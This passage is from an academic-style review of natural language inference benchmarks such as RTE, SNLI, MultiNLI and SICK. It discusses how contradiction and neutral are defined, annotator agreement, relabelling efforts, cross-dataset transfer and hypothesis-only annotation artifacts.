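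A hypothesis can be very unlikely without contradicting the text, though, because the text must also count against it. Lecture slides on a University of Washington course site define a contradiction as a hypothesis that is highly unlikely given what the text describes. By that definition, the text "A woman bought a lottery ticket" would contradict the hypothesis "She won the jackpot," even though buying a ticket doesn't count against winning.

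De Marneffe and colleagues also disagreed with Zaenen and colleagues about reported claims. In one of their examples, eyewitnesses said that a man named de Menezes jumped over the turnstile at a London subway station, while leaked documents suggested that he walked in casually. Both sentences can be true, since each only reports what a source said. De Marneffe and colleagues still labelled the pair a contradiction, because a program that looks for discrepancies should find this one. The label suits that use, but it ignores the distinction between what an author asserts and what someone else claims, which Zaenen and colleagues had wanted annotators to respect.

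When de Marneffe and colleagues relabelled data from the first three challenges by these rules, they found few contradictions, ranging from 9 percent of pairs in the RTE-3 test set to 20 percent in part of the RTE-1 development data. About a third of SNLI pairs are contradictions, by design.

A program that only looks for entailment can often ignore whether two sentences are about the same thing. If a text gives the diameter of Pluto's moon as about 25 miles and the hypothesis gives Titan's as 5,100 kilometers, the program can rule out entailment without checking whether the moons are the same. A program that looks for contradictions has to recognize that they are different moons, or it will report a conflict between the two diameters.

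Short texts rarely make explicit whether they describe the same event, so de Marneffe and colleagues adopted a rule that annotators should assume compatible noun phrases refer to the same thing unless there was clear evidence against it. In one example, a woman stabbed her partner because she didn't want to watch Germany's final match, and in the paired sentence a woman passionately wanted to watch the game. A reader who saw the sentences together would probably think they describe the same woman, though nothing proves it. NIST used the same guidelines for the RTE-3 pilot.

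Applying the rule requires knowing how often such events happen. One report says that five Iraqi soldiers died on a Friday in a bombing near Beiji, and another that three died on a Saturday when gunmen attacked their convoy near Adhaim. Such attacks were so frequent at the time that these were almost certainly separate events. But Kennedy could be murdered only once, so "President Kennedy was assassinated in Texas" contradicts "Kennedy's murder occurred in Washington."

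### One boat or two

Bowman and colleagues thought this problem made it impossible to determine the correct label for some pairs in earlier datasets. They considered two simple conventions, and found that both give strange results. Annotators can treat the sentences as separate unless the wording connects them, or they can always assume that both describe one event. The last pair in this table comes from SICK and the others from Bowman and colleagues:

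| First sentence | Second sentence | Separate unless connected | Always the same event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean. | A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean. | neutral | contradiction |
| Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court. | I had a sandwich for lunch today. | neutral | contradiction |
| A tourist visited New York. | A tourist visited the city. | neutral | entailment |
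| There is no man chopping a log with an axe. | A man is chopping a tree trunk with an axe. | contradiction | contradiction |

If the two sentences can describe different events, there may be two boats, and both reports can be true. Almost the only contradictions left are between a sweeping statement, such as "There is no man...", and a counterexample. If the sentences must describe the same event, the boat can't have sunk in two oceans, so they contradict each other. But the same assumption makes the court appointment and the sandwich a contradiction, because no single event is both an appointment and a lunch. Entailment is affected too, because the second sentence of the tourist pair follows only if "the city" is New York.

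De Marneffe and colleagues' rule avoids the sandwich problem by assuming a shared event only where the descriptions are compatible. The workers who labelled SICK had no rule. According to *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference* (Kalouli, Buis and colleagues, 2019), they were given one example of each label and weren't told that the sentences came from captions. In one pair, the first sentence says that a woman is carrying a bag and the second says that a woman isn't. The workers labelled the pair neutral, presumably because the sentences could describe two different women.

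Bowman and colleagues instead had workers imagine a photo that both sentences describe. With a caption such as "A dog is lying in the grass," a worker can assume that the dog is the most prominent thing in the photo and probably the only dog there. Bowman and colleagues said this greatly reduced the problem but did not solve it. For MultiNLI, the phrase "a situation or event" served the same purpose without a picture.

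Tying both sentences to one photo makes the odd consequences of assuming a single event easier to accept, but doesn't remove them. The caption "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" is paired with the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road," and all five votes were for contradiction. Both things could easily happen on the same day, but one photo couldn't show them both. By this reasoning, a sentence about a sandwich is a false caption for a photo of a court appointment, so "contradiction" in SNLI often means that the hypothesis describes a different picture. A program trained on such pairs learns to treat a change of subject as a conflict, which may be why the network that Bowman and colleagues trained on SNLI labelled so many of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions.

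### Relabelling SICK

Under any fixed convention, contradiction should work in both directions for sentences like these, because if A can't be true together with B, then B can't be true together with A. SICK's workers judged pairs in both directions, but each annotator saw a given pair in only one. Kalouli, Real and de Paiva, in *Correcting Contradictions*, used this to look for inconsistent labels and found 611 pairs, about 6 percent of the corpus:

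| A to B | B to A | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| contradiction | neutral | 327 |
| neutral | contradiction | 276 |
| entailment | contradiction | 8 |

Some of these pairs contained ungrammatical or absurd sentences, and others were mistakes. The researchers traced most of the remaining ones to indefinite articles. One pair is "A fearful little boy is on a climbing wall" and "A fearful little boy is on the ground." A second "a boy" usually introduces a second boy in ordinary English, which supports neutral, but a worker who pictures the same boy in both sentences will choose contradiction. Both labels are reasonable.

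Kalouli and colleagues ignored the articles "a" and "the" and assumed that both sentences describe the same people and event, because labelling all such pairs neutral would have removed most of SICK's disputed contradictions. The rule applied only if each sentence described a single action or state and the two were close enough in meaning. "A man is getting off the car" and "A man is getting into a car" qualify, so they contradict each other. The researchers called the rule a "hard compromise" and admitted that "close enough" is difficult to define and may vary between annotators. Kalouli, Real and de Paiva had already reviewed SICK's 1,513 one-way entailments in a companion paper, *Textual Inference*.

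A later experiment, in 2019, tested whether better instructions would solve the problem. Twelve graduate students judged 224 SICK pairs in both directions, with three students for each. They were asked to imagine the first sentence as a caption, assume that similar descriptions refer to the same person and event, and explain each answer. Their labels differed from SICK's in 17 percent of cases, and they still agreed less often on pairs where it was hard to tell whether the sentences described the same event.

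The explanations show that the students understood the photo in different ways. Given "Two sumo ringers are fighting" and "A man is riding a water toy in the water," some chose contradiction because the subjects and activities were completely different. Kalouli and colleagues considered this a mistake, because the sentences have nothing in common and the first gives no basis for judging the second. They said the same of an SNLI pair that matches a boy carrying a ball in a field of flowers with "dog in pool." But SNLI's workers had to write a definitely false description of the photo, and "dog in pool" is one. Even when annotators imagine a photo, they still have to decide whether an unrelated sentence is false or merely irrelevant.

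Finally, the group relabelled the entire corpus. In *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2022) ran five logic-based programs and automatically accepted a label if the programs and SICK's workers agreed closely enough. They labelled the remaining 3,138 of the 9,927 pairs by hand over two years.

Their guidelines cover 15 kinds of problem. Two sentences with the same verb and opposite subjects, such as "A woman is walking" and "A man is walking," count as a contradiction. If the subject is the same and the actions differ, the label depends on how likely the actions are to happen together. The pair is neutral if the actions are compatible, like walking and dancing, and a contradiction if they are not, like fasting and eating.

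Under the strict standard they called logical, they changed the status of 1,176 pairs, including 112 that they set aside as ungrammatical or absurd. They changed 699 pairs from neutral to contradiction and only 34 from contradiction to neutral. The number of contradictions rose by almost half. These figures show how much the choice of convention matters in a corpus of plain sentences about everyday scenes. They aren't an error rate for the original workers, many of whom had probably just assumed that "a man" meant a different man in each sentence.

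Kalouli and colleagues concluded that no set of guidelines would remove every disagreement, so they allowed two labels per pair, one for strict logic and one for common sense. In strict logic, "The woman is cutting a tomato" is neutral toward "The woman is slicing a tomato", because she may be cutting it into cubes, although most people would probably accept the inference. The two labels differed for 307 pairs. Having both helps with loose word meanings but does little to settle whether two sentences describe the same event, since slightly more neutrals became contradictions under the common-sense labels (713) than under the logical ones.

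### What the neutral label covers

Annotators who can't decide whether a sentence is false or irrelevant are also unsure what neutral means. FraCaS and the RTE-3 pilot used "don't know" and "unknown" for anything the text leaves open, including sentences on a different subject. For neutral, SNLI's workers wrote captions that "might be" true of the photo, which in practice meant adding a plausible detail. A sentence about a sandwich, paired with one about a court appointment, fits "unknown" but makes a poor "might be." Two systems that use the label "neutral" can therefore be learning different categories.

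Plausible details also vary widely in how likely they are. For a later dataset called UNLI, people rated SNLI pairs on a scale from impossible to very likely. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato, 2023) compares these ratings with the original votes. Four of five SNLI votes were neutral for each of two pairs: a singer performing on stage with the hypothesis "A singer is on American idol," and a small boy in a kiddie pool with "Boy cooling off during the summer." The first hypothesis received a likelihood of 0.01 and the second 0.89. Ratings for neutral pairs covered the whole scale, with a cluster near zero, so neutral is not simply the midpoint between contradiction and entailment.

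Nighojkar and colleagues instead propose dividing neutral pairs into two kinds. A pair is a "true neutral" if an annotator finds no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction, and a "conflicting neutral" if the annotator finds strong reasons for both. They discuss an SNLI pair about two people embracing, who face opposite ways if they hug normally and the same way if one hugs the other from behind. The pair has no gold label because the SNLI votes were too divided, but Nighojkar and colleagues would keep it as a conflicting neutral. Voorhees had made a similar suggestion for RTE-3, arguing that disagreement between annotators is evidence that neither yes nor no is right.

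Nighojkar and colleagues knew of no dataset that recorded why annotators had chosen neutral, so they used the annotators' votes as a substitute. They treated neutral pairs with high agreement as true neutrals and those with low agreement as conflicting ones. They trained five language models on four labels instead of three. Models trained to use a general "disagreement" label did worst in every comparison, and those trained to separate high-agreement from low-agreement neutrals did better.

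This result supports the proposal less than it appears to, because models also did better when the researchers split entailment or contradiction by agreement. It mainly counts against putting all disputed pairs into one class. Votes are also a poor guide to annotators' reasons. A conflicting neutral is meant to be a pair where one person sees good reasons on both sides, but three votes for neutral and two for entailment could come from five people who each saw only one side, or from a careless worker. Nighojkar and colleagues acknowledge that annotators' explanations might be a better basis than votes. The conflicting neutrals in SNLI and MultiNLI were slightly longer and harder to read than the true ones, but the researchers call these differences marginal and inconclusive.

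### Which logic the three labels follow

Even if annotators agree on what the sentences describe, the labels can have more than one logical reading. *Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) sets out three. Let $a$ be the premise and $b$ the hypothesis. The symbol $\Box$ means "in every possible situation," $\Diamond$ means "in at least one possible situation," and $\neg$ means "not."

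| Reading | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | $a \to b$ | $a \to \neg b$ | neither |
| Strict | $\Box(a \to b)$ | $\Box(a \to \neg b)$ | $\Diamond(a \land b) \land \Diamond(a \land \neg b)$ |
| Existential import | $\Diamond a \land \Box(a \to b)$ | $\Diamond a \land \Box(a \to \neg b)$ | neither |

The first reading uses the "if... then" of elementary logic, which is false only when $a$ is true and $b$ is false. It can't be right for this task, because no pair could ever be neutral. If $a$ is false, both conditionals are true, and if $a$ is true, one of them must be, because $b$ is either true or false. Blanck and colleagues found that other researchers had nevertheless defined the labels this way.

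The strict reading matches logical entailment and allows neutral pairs. But under it, a premise that can't be true, such as the self-contradictory text about Oswego, both entails and contradicts every hypothesis. The third reading prevents this by requiring the premise to be possible. Every pair then gets exactly one label, and an impossible premise is neutral toward every hypothesis.

Blanck and colleagues argue that SNLI's design supports the third reading. Each premise is a caption of a real photo, so if the caption is accurate, the situation it describes must be possible. They cite a check of 1,000 random pairs in which no premise contradicted itself, so a model trained on SNLI has no examples from which to learn that an impossible premise entails everything. SNLI's labels also can't be used to decide between the second and third readings, which differ only when the premise is impossible.

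The readings do differ in what they allow when the sentences are swapped. On the third reading, if A entails B, then B can never contradict A. On the strict reading it can, but only if A is impossible. The eight SICK pairs labelled as entailment in one direction and contradiction in the other are therefore mislabelled on the third reading, and acceptable on the strict one only if their first sentences describe something impossible. The third reading also allows a contradiction to hold in one direction only, when the hypothesis is impossible. That doesn't justify the labels on the other 603 inconsistent pairs in SICK, since nearly all of its sentences describe ordinary scenes.

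All of this depends on what counts as a situation, which Blanck and colleagues leave open. If a situation is a whole world, one boat can sink in the Pacific while another sinks in the Atlantic, and the pair of sentences is neutral on both the strict and the third reading. If a situation is a scene with a single boat, the sentences contradict. SNLI's unanimous label for the race car and the lonely road makes sense only if a situation covers roughly what one photo shows.

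To compare the three readings with how trained models behave, Blanck and colleagues needed sentences that appear in several pairs. They used SNLI hypotheses as new premises and had language models write an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for each, which linked the pairs into chains. On any of the three readings, if a caption entails a hypothesis and that hypothesis contradicts a third sentence, the caption must also contradict the third sentence. A model that gives the caption and the third sentence another label is inconsistent.

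Such tests are fair only if the rule behind them is valid, and some published rules are invalid. According to one study, if A entails B and A contradicts C, then B must contradict C. The example that Bowman and colleagues gave their workers is a counterexample. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch," but animals can be outdoors while the pets sit on a couch.

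## Do the expert and crowdsourced datasets pose the same task?

Researchers usually treat the PASCAL challenges and the crowdsourced corpora as versions of one task. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025), in a survey of language-understanding tests, describe the three-label form of RTE as "also known as" natural language inference. They illustrate entailment with the premise "I enjoy research work" and the hypothesis "I like reading research papers." Whether an annotator should agree with that label depends on whose instructions they follow. A PASCAL annotator could accept very probable inferences and might well agree. An SNLI worker had to write something definitely true and probably shouldn't agree, because some people enjoy running experiments but find papers dull.

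### The instructions side by side

*The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) revises the same authors' workshop paper on RTE-1 from a year earlier. It adopts the wording "most likely true" and describes a rule about background knowledge that the workshop paper lacks. Annotators were to assume common facts about the world of news, such as that a company has a CEO, but not highly specific ones, such as that Yahoo bought Overture for $1.63 billion. The rule would not have settled the dispute about Nirvana, because the short title of a famous song is neither as general as the first fact nor as obscure as the second.

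One exception among the crowdsourced datasets comes from *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier, 2017), which paired each hypothesis with four captions that different people had written for the same photo. Crowd workers judged whether the hypothesis could "very probably" describe the scene. Lai and colleagues chose this phrase over SNLI's "definitely" to match the PASCAL definition.

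| Dataset | Certainty needed for entailment | Knowledge allowed | Other written rules | Source of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-1 | very probable is enough | common knowledge of the news domain, but no highly specific facts | every part must follow; ignore tense; avoid vague cases | annotators, working from seven application settings |
| RTE-2 | "most likely true"; very probable is enough | common knowledge, with a few examples | every part must follow; entailment runs one way; avoid vague cases | mostly the output of real systems |
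| SNLI | "definitely" true | "what you know about the world" | both sentences describe one photo | workers, writing to fit a label |
| MultiNLI | "definitely correct" | "what you know about the world" | both sentences concern one situation or event | workers, writing to fit a label |
| Lai and colleagues | "definitely (or very probably)" | whatever is probably safe to assume from the captions | details may be missing; if the captions disagree, one must fit; separate events count as "no" | simplified captions of the same photo or another |

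The definition became looser about knowledge and written rules, but its stated standard of certainty became stricter. Dagan and colleagues list several pairs that they labelled true even though the hypothesis was not certain. One text describes Yemen as an Arab, Islamic state, and the hypothesis is that its national language is Arabic. Another dates the first settlements at Jakarta to "perhaps as early as the 5th century AD," and the hypothesis drops the "perhaps." In a third, the government claims that two out of three Americans are fat, and the hypothesis states this as a fact. A careful worker who needed the hypothesis to be definitely true would reject at least the last two.

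PASCAL annotators had to check that every part of a hypothesis followed from the text. SNLI has no such rule, but its wording covers this, because a caption with one unsupported detail isn't definitely true. Nothing in SNLI's main instructions replaces PASCAL's limit on specific knowledge or its advice to avoid vague cases. Lai and colleagues gave untrained workers the PASCAL standard of certainty and a fairly detailed set of rules, which is evidence that crowdsourcing didn't force SNLI's choices.

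### The cardinal under each set of instructions

RTE-1's pair about the cardinal in the May 1993 shootout is useful for comparing the wordings because it is nearly but not completely certain that he died that year.

Under both the RTE-1 and RTE-2 instructions the pair is true, which is also its official label. The guidelines that Poliak reprints discuss a similar case, in which a man named Shapiro has an office in Century City. He might never go there and work somewhere else, but this is so unlikely that annotators were to answer yes. If the instructions from Lai and colleagues are extended from photos to news, their phrase "very probably" also makes the cardinal's death in 1993 an entailment.

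SNLI's wording leaves the answer open. Workers will choose neutral if they take "definitely" literally and entailment if they use the word as people do in conversation. Bowman and colleagues explained only the contradiction label further, telling workers that the pets can't be sitting on a couch because it is impossible for the dogs to be running and sitting at once. A worker who applied an equally strict standard to "definitely true" would reject the cardinal pair as entailment.

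In practice, SNLI workers seem to have used the word loosely. One pair labelled entailment has the premise "A race car driver leaps from a burning car" and the hypothesis "A race car driver escaping danger," although the driver could be performing a stunt. Bowman and colleagues also examined a simple classifier after its first hundred training examples, and one of its strongest signs of entailment was "playing" in the caption together with "outside" in the hypothesis. People also play indoors, but most of the photos show outdoor scenes, so the inference is usually correct.

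Williams and colleagues described entailment in MultiNLI in two ways. They asked workers to write a sentence that was "definitely correct" about the situation or event, but their paper describes that sentence as "necessarily true or appropriate" whenever the premise is true. If the sentence must be necessarily true, the cardinal pair is neutral, because his death in 1993 doesn't necessarily follow from the premise. The pair might count as entailment if the sentence only has to be "appropriate", but they don't define that word, and it doesn't appear in the main instructions that workers saw.

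However, a worker on either corpus would probably never have written this pair. Given the text about the shootout, a worker asked for a definitely correct sentence can write "A cardinal is dead," and one asked for a sentence that might be correct can write "The gang was aiming at the cardinal." Neither is close to the border between entailment and neutral. PASCAL annotators took many of their hypotheses from questions, queries and the output of other programs, which could fall anywhere, so they needed a rule about where the border was. This difference probably explains why a few lines of instructions were enough for SNLI. It also means that the word "definitely" affected the finished corpus less than its strictness suggests.

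### How often annotators agreed

Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the raw agreement behind it:

$$\text{observed agreement} = \kappa \times (1 - \text{chance agreement}) + \text{chance agreement}$$

With three labels and chance agreement of one third, SNLI's kappa of 0.70 corresponds to raw agreement of 0.70 × 2/3 + 1/3, or 80 percent, about the same as for the RTE-1 judges before filtering.

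This comparison is slightly unfair to the crowd workers, who had three labels to choose from instead of two. If one SNLI worker chooses neutral and another chooses contradiction, they disagree, but in RTE-1 both would have answered "false." Bowman and colleagues also report a separate kappa for entailment, which avoids this problem because Fleiss' method treats the other two labels as one. Entailment accounts for about a third of the labels, so chance agreement is (1/3)² + (2/3)², or 5/9. A kappa of 0.72 therefore corresponds to agreement of 0.72 × 4/9 + 5/9, or about 88 percent.

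| Dataset | Choice | Raw agreement | Kappa | Treatment of disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-1 | true or false | about 80% | 0.60 | discarded |
| RTE-2 | yes or no | 89% | 0.78 | discarded |
| RTE-3 | yes or no | 88% | 0.75 | discarded |
| SNLI | entailment or not | about 88% | 0.72 | majority label |
| SNLI | three labels | about 80% | 0.70 | majority label |

The expert and crowdsourced annotators both judged whether the hypothesis follows from the text. SNLI's workers agreed on this more often than the RTE-1 judges and about as often as the RTE-3 annotators. This doesn't show that SNLI's workers shared a clearer idea of entailment. The RTE-1 organizers favoured nontrivial pairs, while SNLI's writers were trying to produce clear cases. The texts also differed, and about 30 selected people did most of SNLI's checking.

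Expertise alone doesn't seem to raise agreement much. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) had six language processing researchers label 100 examples from an expert-written test set with the same three labels. Their kappa was 0.73. If the sample had the same mix of labels as the whole set, they agreed a little over 82 percent of the time, hardly more often than SNLI's crowd workers.

The largest difference is that PASCAL's organizers discarded disputed pairs, while SNLI kept nearly all of them. If Bowman and colleagues had followed the RTE-1 procedure on their 57,000 checked pairs, comparing two judgments for each and discarding every mismatch, they would have lost about 11,000 pairs. Instead, they left about 1,100 without a gold label. Requiring all five annotators to agree would have removed 42 percent of the pairs. A system that misses a PASCAL label has therefore missed one that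 every judge accepted, whereas a system that misses an SNLI label may have given the same answer as two of the five annotators.

Lai and colleagues took a third approach, reviewing the hardest of their 10,000 items by hand and deciding the labels themselves. These were the 10 percent with no majority among five votes and another 16 percent that split three to two between entailment and contradiction. Of all the final labels, 18 percent differed from a majority vote, so besides settling the ties, they must have overruled the majority in about half of the three-to-two splits.

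Their annotators agreed much less than SNLI's. On average, 70 percent of the votes for an item matched its final label, compared with 89 percent in SNLI. For neutral items the figure was only 42 percent, or about two of the five annotators. The looser wording may be partly responsible, because annotators could answer yes if the hypothesis was very probable and no if it was probably wrong, which left a narrow range for neutral. Another possible reason is that the hypotheses came from existing captions and weren't written to fit a label. For example, "Women standing" counts as entailed by a caption in which a young woman gives directions to an older one outside a subway station. An SNLI worker could have written "Two women are talking" instead, which avoids the doubt about whether they were standing.

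### Whether programs trained on one dataset can do the other

Bowman and colleagues tested the same conventional RTE systems on SNLI, SICK and RTE-3, training them separately on each dataset and reducing the labels to entailment and non-entailment. The best system, which used dictionaries of word relations, scored 75.0 percent on SNLI, 78.8 percent on SICK and 63.6 percent on RTE-3. The lower score on RTE-3 doesn't by itself show that the dataset is harder, because its two labels are about equally common. A program that always gives the more frequent label scores 66 percent on SNLI and 71 percent on SICK, but only about 51 percent on RTE-3.

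Measured against those baselines, the system removed about a quarter of the errors on each of the three:

| Test set | Always the commoner answer | Best of the systems | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 66% | 75.0% | 26% |
| SICK | 71% | 78.8% | 27% |
| RTE-3 | 51% | 63.6% | 25% |

The match may be partly luck, and the system had hundreds of times more training data for SNLI than for RTE-3. Still, the three sets look more alike by this measure than by raw accuracy.

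Programs trained on one dataset did much worse on another. Bowman and colleagues' network, trained on SNLI, did badly on SICK and RTE-3. Williams and colleagues found the same problem between the two big crowdsourced corpora. ESIM's accuracy on SNLI fell from 86.7 to 60.7 percent when they trained it on MultiNLI instead of SNLI. Two simpler networks lost more, about 30 points each.

The loss of accuracy between SNLI and MultiNLI is more likely to come from their sentences than from different definitions of entailment, since the two corpora have the most similar instructions of any pair and almost identical agreement figures. MultiNLI has no captions, which are often fragments, and its pairs rarely require a program to decide what could be happening in a single photo. But unfamiliar text alone doesn't always lower accuracy. Within MultiNLI, ESIM scored 72.3 percent on the genres it had trained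 on and 72.1 percent on the five it had not, which include face-to-face conversations and the September 11 report.

A drop in accuracy can therefore come from different subject matter, a different use of the labels, or the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses, and a test score does not separate these causes. A better test would have the same annotators label pairs from several datasets under one set of instructions, roughly as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski later did with five corpora.

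### Four PASCAL editions in one test

Most people who have trained a language model on "RTE" since 2018 have used the merged version of the PASCAL data in GLUE, a collection of nine English language tasks with a public ranking of systems. Wang and colleagues combined RTE-1, RTE-2, RTE-3 and RTE-5. They left out RTE-4 because it was not publicly available, and RTE-6 and RTE-7 because their task of searching through documents doesn't fit the sentence-pair format. Where an edition had three labels, they merged neutral and contradiction into "not entailment."

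The merged dataset has about 2,500 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs. Its annotators worked under different rules, for example on whether to edit the texts. Systems get a single accuracy score for all the test pairs, which doesn't show whether they handle long texts worse than short ones, or questions better than summaries. The merger also removed the distinction between contradiction and neutral just as MultiNLI, which keeps all three labels in GLUE, was making that distinction standard.

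Wang and colleagues classed four of the nine tasks as inference:

| Task in GLUE | What a system receives | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | two sentences | entailment, neutral or contradiction |
| RTE | a text and a hypothesis | entailment or not |
| QNLI | a question and a sentence from Wikipedia | whether the sentence contains the answer |
| WNLI | a sentence with a pronoun, and a version with a name or noun in its place | whether the new version follows |

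QNLI fits the term "natural language inference" least well, because a question can't be true or false, so no text can entail it in any of the senses discussed so far. PASCAL's annotators avoided this problem by turning questions into statements, but QNLI leaves them as questions. The task is useful for finding answers, but it supports Poliak's complaint that the term can refer to almost anything.

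By 2021, systems were close to the reported human scores on both kinds of dataset. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, tested RoBERTa, a network that learns from large amounts of ordinary text before it sees any labelled pairs:

| Dataset | Training pairs | RoBERTa | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (merged) | 2,490 | 87.6% | 93.6% |
| SNLI | 550,152 | 92.7% | – |
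| MultiNLI | 392,702 | 89.7% | 92.0% |

Vania and colleagues judged that SNLI and MultiNLI were no longer useful for distinguishing the strongest models. Their RTE score is imprecise because they tested on only 139 labelled pairs, and a different sample could easily have moved it by five points. It is still well above the 80 percent that won RTE-3. Once networks could learn most of what they needed from unlabelled text, about 2,500 expert-made pairs were enough, so the strongest practical argument for a huge corpus had become much weaker within six years.

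High scores on the crowdsourced corpora also did not guarantee success on harder pairs with the same labels. Vania and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 1.1 million pairs from SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI combined, and it scored 50.8 percent on ANLI's test pairs. ANLI's crowd workers had tested their hypotheses on a model as they wrote, looking for ones it would mislabel.

### Shorter premises and no application

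The kind of text a reader has to understand changed more clearly than the definition did. In FraCaS, 154 of the 346 problems have more than one premise, and a solver has to combine them. SNLI and MultiNLI have a single premise per pair. Lai and colleagues partly returned to the older format by using four captions as premises, and reading the captions together can change the label. When other workers labelled each caption separately against the hypothesis, none of the four labels matched the label for the whole set in 22 percent of the development items. For example, no single caption about some football players was enough to establish "The team waiting," but the four together were.

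Connected text also became rarer. SNLI's captions are short, and MultiNLI's premises are on average about as long as RTE-1's texts, whereas PASCAL's texts had kept getting longer. Giampiccolo and colleagues report that about 17 percent of the RTE-3 test texts were longer than 270 characters, or roughly 45 words. One text in the development set calls Aeschylus the father of Greek tragedy, says how many of his plays survive, names his most famous trilogy and adds that *The Persians* is also well known. The hypothesis is that Aeschylus wrote *The Persians*. The sentence that names the play doesn't mention him, so the reader has to use earlier sentences to tell whose play it is. A few MultiNLI premises are very long, up to 401 words, but workers could write about any part of them.

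The connection to applications also disappeared. RTE-3 includes a report that a digital rights group has asked Italy's government to investigate Sony, paired with the hypothesis that the government is investigating Sony. The pair belongs to the information extraction setting, and the correct answer is no. A program that fills in a table of investigations could easily record the request as an investigation, so it needs to make the distinction this pair tests. A contradiction in SNLI is a sentence a worker made up about a photo. It may test the same understanding of language, but it doesn't correspond to anyone's search, question or summary.

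Williams and colleagues instead wanted to measure how well a network represents the meaning of sentences, and they valued the task because it requires little else. For that purpose, a connection to search or summarization would interfere. Poliak objects that researchers then used the large corpora mostly to compete for the top score, and seldom to test language understanding in systems built for other tasks.

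The original purpose returned in a new form, because automatic summaries need to be checked. Poliak describes a 2019 attempt to use models trained on SNLI to detect errors in these summaries and pick the best of several candidates. The models weren't accurate enough to rely on for ranking. A year later, other researchers trained newer models on ANLI and found them significantly more accurate at choosing between summaries. Both the model and the training data had changed, so the improvement can't be credited to the data alone.

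## What hypotheses written by crowd workers give away

SNLI's workers had many hypotheses to write, and their instructions gave them no reason to vary their sentences. Someone who has to produce a true, a possibly true and a false sentence again and again will tend to fall back on routines. One SNLI caption describes a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. Its three hypotheses follow three common routines:

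| Label | Hypothesis | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | use a vaguer, more general description |
| neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | add a purpose |
| contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | add a negation |

Each hypothesis follows the instructions. But if many workers use the same routines, the wording of a hypothesis becomes a clue to its label, and a program can learn that clue instead of comparing the hypothesis with the premise. Researchers call such a regularity an annotation artifact.

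### Guessing the label without the premise

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured how much the hypotheses give away by training a simple text classifier without the premises. Its only inputs were the words of the hypothesis and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0 percent of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. The best programs in the original SNLI paper, which used both sentences, had scored about 78 percent. On MultiNLI the classifier scored 53.9 percent for genres it had trained on and 52.3 percent for the others, compared with about 35 percent for always choosing the most common label.

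The researchers looked for the clues by calculating the pointwise mutual information between each word $w$ and each label $c$:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\, p(c)}$$

This is zero if the word is no more common with that label than chance would predict, and positive if it is more common. In SNLI, "animal," "instrument" and "outdoors" point to entailment, because workers replaced a dog, a guitar or a beach with something more general. "Tall," "sad," "favorite" and "because" point to neutral. Negations such as "nobody" and "no" point to contradiction, and so does "sleeping," since someone asleep can't be doing whatever the caption describes. "Cat" also points to contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

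The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Workers seem to have written some entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses, every word comes from the premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the others.

Some of these habits may come from SNLI's instructions. In the example about the two dogs, the true sentence uses the words "animals" and "outdoors," and the neutral one adds a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues think this example primed the workers. But its false sentence contains no negation, so the example can't explain why workers used negation in their own false sentences, which is the most obvious clue.

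The researchers then split the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. They tested three of the best programs of the time on each group:

| Program | SNLI: all | Easy | Hard | MultiNLI: all | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
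| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

(The MultiNLI figures are for the genres in the training data.)

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the field had overestimated its progress and that the programs relied heavily on artifacts. The drop of about 20 points supports the first claim, but the second is probably too strong. The hard pairs are those whose wording led the sorting classifier to the wrong label, so it scores zero on them by definition. DIIN still labelled 72.7 percent of SNLI's hard pairs correctly, which it could hardly have done without using the premise. Easy pairs make up 67 percent of the test set and about 72 percent of DIIN's correct answers, only slightly more than their share.

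Deleting the easy pairs would not fix the data. If researchers removed every contradiction that contains "no," the word would remain only in entailed and neutral hypotheses and become a clue to those labels. Deleting easy pairs would also remove useful examples, such as those showing that a dog is an animal. The problem is that the workers' sentences cover only a narrow part of what people could have written, though the artifacts do not make any of the labels wrong.

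### The same test on ten datasets

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets, using a neural network that read only the hypotheses. People had written the hypotheses to fit a label in two of the datasets, and had only judged pairs from elsewhere in five. Researchers had automatically converted the other three from data for other language tasks.

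| Source of the pairs | Dataset | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| written to fit a label | SNLI | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| written to fit a label | MultiNLI (development set) | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| judged | SICK | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| judged | four captions per hypothesis (Lai and colleagues) | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| judged | Add-one RTE (one adjective added or removed) | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| judged | SciTail (school science) | 60.0% | 66.6% |
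| judged | JOCI (common sense) | 57.3% | 62.6% |
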